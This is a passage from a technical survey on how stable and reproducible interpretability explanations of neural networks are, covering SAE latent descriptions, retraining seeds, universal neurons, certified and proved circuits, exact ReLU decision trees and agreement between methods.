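These replies support particular latents more than they support the average score. A latent that responds to many different words for the same idea is hard to attribute to random weights, but the average score doesn't show how many such latents there are. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely running a random network as a baseline and measuring how abstract the latents are. It is also useful to check whether latents recur across SAE seeds, since recurrence did distinguish trained from random weights in GPT-2.

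### Training a model to write better descriptions

The original procedure scores a description only after it is written, so the score can't be used to improve it. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead use activations as a training signal for the explainer, which is a version of the language model under study. They add a latent's decoder direction to the explainer's activations at a placeholder word and ask the explainer to describe the feature.

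The explainer first learns from existing descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE latents. It then writes six candidate descriptions for each latent. Another model writes four texts from each candidate, and the researchers record the latent's highest activation on these texts. Two rounds of training teach the explainer to prefer the best candidate over a plausible one whose texts produce weaker activations.

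In the main test, a language model writes ten new texts from a description, and the score is the share of texts that reach half of the latent's highest recorded activation. On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, SAEExplainer's descriptions scored 58.4%, compared with 33.9% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions and 55.7% for descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neuronpedia's description of one latent in Gemma-2-9B was about web development and programming syntax, and a text written from it didn't activate the latent at all. SAEExplainer's description correctly mentioned the Dart programming language. In another test, three people used the descriptions to choose which of two texts activated a latent. They were right about 43.7 times out of 50 with SAEExplainer and 31 times with Neuronpedia, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

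However, the main test is closer to precision than to recall. "Mentions of rivers" would do well on it even if the latent also responds to lakes. The training could encourage narrow descriptions, because it rewards the single highest activation. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to ten, the main score rose, but the descriptions became worse at predicting how a latent affects the model's output. They suspect that the descriptions had become too narrow.

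### Steady averages and changing descriptions

He and colleagues trained SAEExplainer with four random seeds, which also changed the latents it learned from, and tested each version on the same 100 latents from Gemma-2-9B:

| Test | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts that activate the latent | 41.8% | 41.9% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| Matching texts activate it more than unrelated ones | 78% | 79% | 75% | 78% |
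| Description matches the latent's effect on output | 67% | 70% | 71% | 68% |

The averages barely change between runs, so the training method is reliable in that sense, but they don't show that a latent receives the same description each time. On the second test, 78 latents passed with seed 42 and 78 with seed 45. As few as 56 may have passed with both seeds, in which case 44 of the 100 latents changed result without affecting the average. The number that changed is probably smaller, because the totals vary by 1.7 points, and they would typically vary by about 4 if every latent passed at random with the same probability. Even a latent that passes every time could be described as "rivers" in one run and "lakes" in the next.

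The closest direct measurement is by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They described about 250 latents from each of two language models several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. To measure whether each latent kept its score, they used the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

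where the first variance is between latents and the second is between repeated scores of the same latent. If two latents score 0.9 and 0.5 in one run and swap scores in the next, the average stays at 0.7, but all the variation is within latents. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Prediction of every token | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
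| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Values below 0.5 count as poor. An ordinary rerun draws new examples, and doing so left almost no consistency in the token-prediction scores. For both token prediction and detection, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. An analyst who picks the best-described latents for further study may therefore be choosing largely by luck. Comparisons of averages, such as the one between trained and random networks, are much less affected by this noise.

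Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the descriptions using standard measures of text similarity. Similarity stayed high even when the scores changed a lot. This is encouraging, but such measures can also be high for descriptions with different meanings. For example, He and colleagues used another text model and found an average similarity of 0.38 to 0.48 between descriptions of latents that pointed in very different directions. A stricter comparison would apply both descriptions to the same sentences and measure the overlap between the sentences each one matches, as for circuits. "Rivers" and "rivers and lakes" are similar phrases, but their overlap is only 0.5 if sentences about rivers and sentences about lakes are equally common.

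Descriptions are easier to compare when they have to come from a fixed list. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, label each neuron of an image network 100 times, each time resampling the probe pictures with replacement. They report the smallest set of labels that accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results. Labels from Network Dissection varied less than those from CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to words with an image-and-text model.

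Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the best label. The proof assumes that this label is on the list and beats every other by a clear margin. It also treats the 100 results as independent, although they all come from the same original pictures. Resampling those pictures can't show whether the labels would change with a different collection, and Network Dissection's labels often do.

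## Explanations of the same architecture after retraining

Retraining produces a different network. If the new one is equally accurate but computes its outputs differently, a faithful explanation should change as well.

How much an explanation should change after retraining depends on the method. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, methods that use only outputs, such as surrogate trees and exact SHAP values, should give the same explanation for both. Methods that examine a network's internals, such as SAEs and circuit analysis, may correctly give different explanations. If the two networks agree only on realistic inputs, even SHAP may explain them differently, because it also runs them on artificial inputs made by mixing records.

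### Unreliable explainer or different networks

When an analyst retrains a network and explains it again, a different variable may rank as most important. The explainer may be unreliable, or the two networks may really differ. One explanation of each network can't distinguish these possibilities, so a study has to vary the training seed and the explainer's seed separately, as Hwang and colleagues did with SHAP.

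A full grid, with several explainer runs for each of several networks, is better still. The variance of an importance score $e$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb E_s[e]\big)}_{\text{between networks}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_f\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(e)\big]}_{\text{between reruns}}$$

Suppose two runs on network A score a variable at 0.30 and 0.34, and two runs on network B score it at 0.50 and 0.54. The network averages are 0.32 and 0.52, which gives a variance of 0.01 between networks. The variance between reruns on the same network is 0.0004, so about 96% of the variation comes from training.

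A deterministic explainer makes the second part zero, but it can still misrepresent both networks.

### Equally accurate networks that use different variables

Suppose a program predicts heating bills from a home's floor area $x_1$ and its number of radiators $x_2$. Both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.98. The true bill is $(x_1+x_2)/2$ plus noise with variance 0.5. One training run produces a network that outputs $x_1$, and another produces one that outputs $x_2$. Each has a mean squared error of

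$$0.5+\tfrac14\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1-x_2)=0.5+\tfrac14\,(0.04)=0.51$$

The best possible predictor scores 0.50. A test set of ordinary homes gives no reason to prefer either network, even though one relies entirely on floor area and the other entirely on radiators. For a large home with underfloor heating and no radiators, the first network would predict a high bill and the second a low one.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term "underspecification" for this problem, meaning that the data and training procedure don't determine which of many good predictors results. The existence of many equally accurate models is also called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

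In the heating example, the two explanations contradict each other, though each is faithful to its network. Averaging them would give each variable half the importance, which is false of both networks but a reasonable summary of what this kind of training produces. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes a more cautious summary from 2023, a consensus partial order, which combines the competing rankings but can leave some pairs of variables unordered. Here it would not rank floor area and radiators against each other.

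*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* points out that a tree-based model and a linear model can classify a person identically but imply different advice about what that person should change.

### Two hundred text classifiers per dataset

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, removed the explainer's randomness by using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a deterministic method that traces an output back through the layers and gives each token a relevance score. They fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model on each dataset, changing only the seed. The seed set the order of the training texts, which neurons were temporarily switched off during training, and the starting weights of the final classification layer. They kept only networks whose accuracies didn't differ significantly, and only texts that all of these networks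 classified the same way.

To measure stability, they correlated each network's explanation $e_i$ of a text with the average explanation from the other networks, $\bar e_{-i}$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{corr}\big(e_i,\bar e_{-i}\big)$$

This measure gives higher correlations than comparing pairs does, because averaging removes much of the noise from one side of the comparison. If each explanation is a shared pattern plus independent noise of equal variance, two explanations correlate at 0.5, but each correlates at about 0.7 with the average of 99 others.

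The first task was to sort ten-word sentences by whether they contained "John" or "James", the only feature that separated the classes. All 100 networks kept for this test had perfect accuracy, and their explanations were almost identical, with high relevance only on the name. Shuffling the words in the training and test sentences made the explanations slightly less stable.

Next, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Stability for that class fell to about 0.7. The networks may all have learned the same rule, "no John", but LRP can't show it because it assigns relevance only to words that are present. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from this limit of LRP, even though LRP is deterministic.

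In the last comparison, one set of networks separated astrophysics from number theory abstracts with 99.8% accuracy, and another separated news reports from opinion pieces with about 96%. Stability differed more between these two tasks than between classes or word orders. Loncour and colleagues suggest that this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but the texts also differed in length and language.

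Each of these explanations is local, giving one score per token of a single text. They don't directly show whether a list of the most important words over a whole dataset would stay the same after retraining. As with SHAP, averaging the scores over the dataset would remove only the differences that vary from text to text. The experiment also probably understates the effect of full retraining, because it started every copy from the same pretrained weights and left out the texts on which the networks visibly disagreed.

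Retraining doesn't always change explanations much. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) compared networks that predict which protein fragments an immune cell's receptor will bind. For each of two architectures, networks trained from three different seeds had similar explanations, although the comparison was visual. Using a different explanation method on the same network could change the explanation.

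### Sign changes that leave the output alone

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reports that a deep network's importance scores flipped sign between training seeds, while a boosted ensemble of trees gave a single concentrated explanation across seeds. It also gives a reason to interpret the flips cautiously. A two-class classifier often computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and its probabilities depend only on the difference between the two. Suppose one network's logits are $-x$ and $x$, and another's are $-4x$ and $-2x$. The difference is $2x$ in both, so the networks give identical probabilities for every input. But raising $x$ increases the second class's logit in the first network and lowers it in the second, so explanations of that logit have opposite signs even though explanations of the difference agree.

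*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) found a similar ambiguity in vision transformers. These networks keep a list of numbers, called a patch token, for each image patch. A separate class token collects information from the patches, and the final classifier takes this token as input. Many researchers apply the same classifier to every patch token and take the resulting map to show where the network detects, say, an elephant.

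Schaffer and colleagues used local maps to describe a network globally. For each image, they compared the average score for the correct class inside the object with the average outside it. They called a network aligned if the object scored higher in at least two thirds of images, inverted if it did so in less than one third, and unexplainable in between.

Of 25 publicly available classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. Two classifiers with the same ViT-B/16 architecture and accuracies of about 92% were at opposite extremes. The object scored higher in 98.7% of images for one and in 6.4% for the other, which was trained with a different optimisation method.

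To isolate the effect of the seed, they trained small transformers on artificial images, each a patch of structured pixels placed in random noise. The contrast in variance between object and background strongly influenced the pattern but didn't fully determine it. For one configuration, three training seeds gave one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable network. In others, one seed out of three differed from the usual pattern. These examples were chosen for display, so they don't show how often seeds disagree, and nobody has run the same test on full-sized vision transformers.

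Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a tiny transformer can compute the best possible classification rule in all three ways, with identical logits. A simplified version shows why. Let an image have three patches, with evidence for "cat" of 6 in the object and 1 in each of two background patches. Attention adds $\alpha$ times the total, 8, to every token, and the final classifier divides by $\alpha$. The class token starts at 0, so its score is always 8. A patch with evidence $p$ scores $8+p/\alpha$:

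| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object patch | Background patch | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 9 | Aligned |
| −1 | 8 | 2 | 7 | Inverted |
| 100 | 8 | 8.06 | 8.01 | Almost no difference |

All three networks reach the output by adding up the same evidence in the same way. The inverted map does not mean that the network recognises cats by their background. The maps reflect a real difference in the weights, but not the one people usually infer from them.

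### What recurs inside retrained language models

The neurons in a layer, like the latents of an SAE, can end up in any order after retraining, so researchers search the whole layer or network for matching components.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each and looked for neurons that activated on the same inputs. With thousands of candidates, every neuron has a fairly good match by luck, so they subtracted a baseline. For neuron $i$ in one model, the excess correlation over the other four models $m$ is

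$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_m\Big(\max_j\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}-\max_j\bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with a single neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a direction in a randomly rotated copy of a layer. The rotation keeps the layer's information but mixes its neurons. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 counts as universal at the threshold of 0.5 if the baseline is 0.2, but not if it is 0.5.

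Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 small. Universal neurons usually had clear meanings, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma. A catalogue of what each neuron in one GPT-2 does would therefore mostly not apply to a retrained copy. The copies may still contain the same information, spread differently over their neurons.

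Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 small models. The universal share rose from 4.7% to 5.7% between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and over 80% of universal neurons stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold used. At the last checkpoint it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions much more than setting all the others to zero. That is surprising because there are over 16 times as many of the others, and I would want to see it replicated before relying on it.

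Attention heads recur more often than neurons, but not equally in every layer. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of their smaller architectures and five of each 12-layer one. They compared each head with those in the same layer of another copy and matched it to the one whose attention pattern had the highest cosine similarity. In one eight-layer model, average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Because attention weights are never negative, even unrelated heads score above zero, so 0.70 is weaker agreement than it appears. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads in deeper models more stable and barely affected prediction quality. Two laboratories with equally good models may therefore find different amounts of agreement because they used different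 optimisers.

Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running sum to which all components add their outputs, was more stable than the heads. Part of this gap may come from their use of a different measure for the residual stream, which ignores rotations. *Logic Before Language* (2026) similarly found that the pattern of similarity between layers had a correlation above 0.99 across three seeds.

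The time at which a component appears in training can be more predictable than its location in the model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examined attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. Their location varied, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured where these heads attend but not what they contribute to the output.

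Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether features have similar relations to each other in different models, even if the features point in different directions. They paired SAE latents that activated on the same tokens, then compared the two sets of decoder directions with measures that ignore rotation. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, one such measure gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter one, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195. They typically kept about 20% of the pairs after removing latents for punctuation and pairs with no top token in common. The result is good evidence of shared structure among those features, but little evidence about the rest. The study also compared different models rather than retrained copies of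 one model, and SAE latents vary with the SAE's own seed even on a fixed network.

A direction found in one network may not be reusable after retraining, even if the two networks have similar geometry. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) took one seed of Pythia-70M and built three steering vectors, which are directions that shift a model's output when added to its activations. When applied unchanged to other seeds, the vectors altered the predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original network. A monitor or intervention built on such a direction would need to be rebuilt after retraining.

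### Claims about a network and claims about a recipe

Trott distinguishes claims about one trained model from claims about a population of models. For retraining, the population is every network that a given recipe (architecture, data and training settings) could produce. The same finding often supports a specific claim about one network and a looser one about the recipe:

| About one network | About the training recipe |
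|---|---|
| It predicts heating bills from floor area | Its networks use floor area, radiators or a mixture |
| Head 5 in layer 3 attends to the previous token | Some head learns to do this after about 2 billion tokens |
| Object patches score lower than the background | Different seeds can produce either pattern |
| This direction represents positive sentiment | Some features have similar relations to each other across networks |

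Claims in the left column need tests on the network in question, and retraining can't refute them. A bank that retrains its lending model needs a new explanation for the new model, however stable the old one was. Claims in the right column need several retrained networks. If a finding holds in all $n$ of them, the 95% upper limit on the share of networks where it fails is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If every network tested has a property, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of networks without it is 63% for three networks, 45% for five and 6% for 50. Three matching seeds are therefore weak evidence for a claim about a training recipe, though a single clear exception refutes the claim that every network trained this way has the property.

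## What fixed seeds, averaging, exact methods and proofs can guarantee

Researchers have several general ways to make explanations more reproducible, and each guarantees something different:

| Approach | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | The same result on the same set-up | Identical software and arithmetic | Almost none, but it hides the spread |
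| Averaging many runs | An estimate of the average result and its spread | Independent runs | Many runs |
| Convex or closed-form method | One answer for given data | A single best solution | Only simple explanations qualify |
| Exact description | The same outputs as the network | Units made of straight pieces | The number of pieces can explode |
| Proof | A bound for every input in a stated set | A precise claim and a small enough network | Long computation or a loose bound |
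| Agreement between methods | Nothing by itself | Methods with different errors | Several methods |

### Fixed seeds and rounding

A fixed seed helps others check that the published code produced the published result, but it gives no information about the results other seeds would produce. Everyone who reuses the published seed will get the same top variable, even if a different variable would rank first under 40% of seeds.

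The same seed can also give different numbers, because computers round. The common 32-bit format can store 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the number between them, so the order of a sum matters:

$$(16{,}777{,}216+1)+1=16{,}777{,}216$$

$$16{,}777{,}216+(1+1)=16{,}777{,}218$$

A graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads. Some routines add the partial sums in the order the threads finish, which varies between runs. Another processor or software version may split the sum differently.

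The resulting differences are usually tiny, but a later step can enlarge them. If two variables have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can swap their ranks. In a long optimisation the differences can build up, as in Bladon and Bent's synthetic images. Many software libraries have a deterministic mode that fixes the order of operations. This mode is often slower, and it generally doesn't guarantee the same result on different hardware.

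### Averages and votes

Running a method with many seeds shows how much the result varies, and averaging the runs reduces the noise, as it does for TCAV scores. The usual 95% interval around the average shows where the long-run average probably lies, but not where the next run will fall or whether the explanation is faithful.

Suppose ten runs give a variable an importance of 0.9 and ten give it 0.1. The average is 0.5, with a confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.7 that contains none of the 20 results. With 2,000 runs split the same way, the interval narrows to 0.48–0.52, but the more precise average still combines two incompatible explanations. A plot of the individual results would show the two groups.

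*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses votes instead of averages. It runs a circuit-discovery method on many random subsets of the examples, deleting each example with probability $p$. A component enters the circuit if more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs select it, and stays out if more than $\tau$ reject it. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

This gives a guarantee against small changes to the examples. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$ a random subset contains none of them, so the changes can lower a component's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. A share above $\tau$ therefore stays above one half if $p^r\ge1.5-\tau$, which allows

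$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

changes. With $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.9$, the guarantee covers five changes. With $p=0.5$ it covers none. Protecting a circuit against five changes to a set of 200 prompts would thus mean running the discovery method on only about 20 prompts at a time.

By this argument, a component's share could fall from 96% to 55%. A fresh run on the changed examples might then abstain on it, though a majority would still select it. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the procedure estimates the shares from a limited number of runs. Another laboratory collecting its own prompts would also make far more than five changes.

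In tests on image networks and GPT-2 small, the procedure raised accuracy on unusual kinds of image by up to 56%, and circuits for language tasks needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same or better accuracy. A circuit for crocodiles lost units that responded to birds. However, the vote would still keep an irrelevant component if the discovery method selected it every time.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

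In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. If 1,000 places contain only noise, a test with a 5% error rate will flag about 50 of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result for BERT with random weights. A simple classifier using the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews could partly predict whether a sentence was positive or negative. As with Heap and colleagues' random networks, the information came from the text.

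The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. If $a_f(q)$ is the network's answer to question $q$ and $a_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ implies, the quantity to minimise is the average error

$$L(e)=\mathbb E_q\left[d\big(a_f(q),a_e(q)\big)\right]$$

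where $d$ measures the difference between two answers. Explanations can then go wrong in four ways, which need different remedies:

| Problem | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The top variable changes with the seed | More runs or data |
| Poor fit | No small tree imitates the network well | A wider choice of explanations |
| Several equally good explanations | The yearly-income and monthly-income trees | New kinds of question, or a narrower choice of explanations |
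| Wrong quantity | A layer contains a concept that the network may not use | A test of the actual claim |

More runs help only with the first problem. More real applicants can't separate the two income trees, for instance, but questions about invented applicants can. Asking fewer questions can't help, because an explanation that fit all the answers perfectly will still fit the remaining ones. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because two can be equally simple. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

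It also recommends comparing results with those from networks that lack the supposed mechanism. If $b$ out of $B$ randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

$$\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

If all 20 randomised networks score lower than the trained one, the p-value is $1/21\approx0.048$, just below the usual 5% threshold. The test can take little compute, because a researcher can randomise a single block of layers or rotate the activations at one layer without retraining anything. Randomising every weight tests whether training made a difference, while randomising one block tests whether that block matters. A low p-value doesn't show that the explanation is correct or unique.

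### Methods with one answer for given data

Some methods involve no random choices. For example, difference-of-means CAVs and ordinary least-squares lines are each computed with a simple formula. Other methods minimise a strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl and has a single lowest point, so every starting point leads to the same answer if the program runs for long enough.

A convex loss that isn't strictly convex can have a flat valley instead. Suppose an analyst rescales yearly and monthly income so that they are equal for every applicant, and a network outputs the yearly figure. The linear surrogate

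$$a\times\text{yearly}+b\times\text{monthly}$$

fits perfectly whenever $a+b=1$. Adding a very small penalty on $a^2+b^2$ makes the answer unique, with $a$ and $b$ both about 0.5. Every analyst will now get the same surrogate, but half of its weight is on a variable that the network ignores.

The exact solution also depends on the data, so two analysts who both compute it can still disagree if their inputs are distributed differently. For example, a least-squares line fitted to $\max(0,x)$ has a slope of 1 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 0.5 if they are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

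### Exact descriptions made of linear pieces

The graph of a ReLU unit has two straight pieces, one flat and one sloping. A network of such units is therefore also made of straight pieces. Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units:

$$h_1=\max(0,x-2)\qquad h_2=\max(0,x-4)$$

Its output is $h_1-2h_2$. Each unit switches on at one point, which divides the inputs into three ranges:

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
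|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Off | Off | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | On | Off | $x-2$ |
| Above 4 | On | On | $(x-2)-2(x-4)=6-x$ |

This is a complete global explanation of the network. An analyst could also write it as a tree with two questions, "is $x$ above 2?" and "is $x$ above 4?", and a formula at the end of each path. The explanation needs no probe data or random seed, and it is correct for every input. The order of the questions can change the shape of the tree but not the function it computes.

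*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes the same conversion for larger networks, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree. Once you know which units are on, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. In one of Aytekin's examples, a network with four hidden units had learned to approximate $x^2$. The full tree had 16 leaves, but only five could be reached. Those five showed that the network had not learned the symmetry of $x^2$, since its outermost boundaries were at −1.16 and 1.

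The difficulty is the number of pieces. With $N$ ReLU units there are $2^N$ patterns of on and off, so 64 units in the first layer already give about $1.8\times10^{19}$. Many patterns may be impossible, such as $h_2$ on and $h_1$ off in the example above. For one layer of $N$ units and $n$ inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{N}{i}$$

With 64 units, up to 65 activation patterns can occur for one input, about 184 billion for ten, and all $2^{64}$ for 64 or more. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this growth to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves by a network with only $M$ neurons.

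In practice, programs list only the pieces that some data reach. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, listed them for a network with two inputs and 22 hidden units. Its 20,000 training points reached 266 pieces, out of about 4.2 million possible patterns. Training with constraints that favour few, nonnegative weights reduced the number of pieces reached to 41. Similar constraints barely changed the accuracy of a network that distinguished coats from pullovers (86.7% against 86.8%). But training with constraints produces a different network, so it can't be used to explain one already in use.

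Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, also build only the branches that the training data reach. Their trees matched the original networks up to rounding error. Based on tests with much smaller networks, they estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. An earlier algorithm that built the whole tree would need about $10^{49}$ years.

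Leaving out unused branches makes the problem manageable, but the description is then guaranteed to be exact only on the pieces it lists. In the lending example, an applicant from South with an income of 45,000 might fall into a piece that no previous applicant had reached. The program can add the missing piece when such a person applies, but an auditor who read the earlier description would not have known about it.

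Exact trees are also hard to read because each question can involve every input variable. Monke and colleagues therefore reduce them to importance scores, though they acknowledge that people define importance differently. Any such summary loses information. For example, the opposite slopes of 1 and −1 in the three-piece network can cancel in an average.

Networks with smooth units can't be converted into an exact finite tree, because matching a curve exactly would take infinitely many straight pieces. The attention layers in current language models aren't made of straight pieces either, so a finite tree can only approximate them.

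### Proofs that cover every input

A proof can establish a property of a network without describing everything the network does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers from different seeds to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

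The researchers found that the networks' single attention head pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. They used this explanation to write programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The proof consists of a mathematical argument that the program's answer is always a valid lower bound, together with a record of running it on the network's weights. They measured its length by the number of arithmetic operations:

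| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Use the whole explanation without one refinement | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because, for this type of network, correct answers on the simpler inputs guarantee correct answers on the more complicated ones built from them. The third proof is 16 times shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker.

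The shorter proofs are weaker because they use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose one part of a network contributes $y$ to a score and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. A proof that bounds the parts separately has to add their minimums, 0 and −10, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. The refinement in the table reduces this loss by combining terms that depend on the same quantity before taking the worst case.

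These losses accumulate in larger networks. If 100 errors of 0.01 have independent random signs, their total is typically around 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to short proofs and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up.

The accuracy guaranteed by the second proof had a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points across the 151 networks, which is good evidence that the explanation still holds when a network is retrained on this task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade mechanistic explanations, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. Both measures are necessary, because running every input gives the tightest bound without any explanation. Even when a proof is short and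 its bound is tight, a different explanation might support an equally good proof.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies proofs to circuits in small image networks. It joins a network and its circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. A verification program checks whether their outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every possible small change to the chosen images. The search for a circuit removes a component only if the program can prove that the outputs will still stay within that tolerance.

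Ordinary circuits, tested only on sampled inputs, passed this check in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proved circuits all passed and were only slightly larger. Finding a proved circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for an ordinary one. Current verification programs can't handle the largest models.

Proved circuits aren't necessarily unique or minimal. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components:

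| Component | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_3$ | $v_4$ | $v_5$ | $v_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | 0 |

The output is the XOR of all six components, which always equals $x_2$. $v_1$ alone gives the right output for every input, and so does the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$. A search that starts with all six and removes one at a time can remove only $v_6$, because removing any other component changes the output. It stops with five components when one would be enough. All three circuits are provably faithful, but they describe different ways of computing the output.

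### Agreement between different methods

Where no exact answer or proof is available, researchers often check whether several methods agree. *How can we trust opaque systems?* turns this into a formal criterion. If $X(f)$ and $\hat X(f)$ are two methods' explanations of a network $f$, and $\phi$ converts the second into the same form as the first, the distance between them should be small:

$$d\big(X(f),\phi(\hat X(f))\big)<\varepsilon$$

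The methods must measure the same thing. Ordinary and conditional permutation importance, for example, don't, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two methods each try to identify the most important of ten variables, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong variables, they agree on a wrong one in $0.2^2/9\approx0.4\%$ of cases and on the right one in 64%, so an agreed answer is wrong only 0.7% of the time. If they always make the same mistake, they always agree, and the agreed answer is wrong 20% of the time.

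Shared mistakes are quite likely in practice. Permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP all run the network on unrealistic records, so if it behaves strangely on those, all three may exaggerate the importance of the same variable.

The paper notes that all the methods may be wrong together, so it also tests each method by itself. A method should give similar explanations for similar networks and different ones for different networks. Some methods fail badly, producing similar heatmaps for trained and untrained networks. However, the result depends on how the researcher defines similarity between networks. The paper suggests comparing their outputs, but allows that architecture may sometimes need to be considered too. On ordinary homes, the two heating networks from the previous section have very similar outputs, so this test could penalise a method for correctly reporting that one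 uses floor area and the other uses radiators.

### What to report

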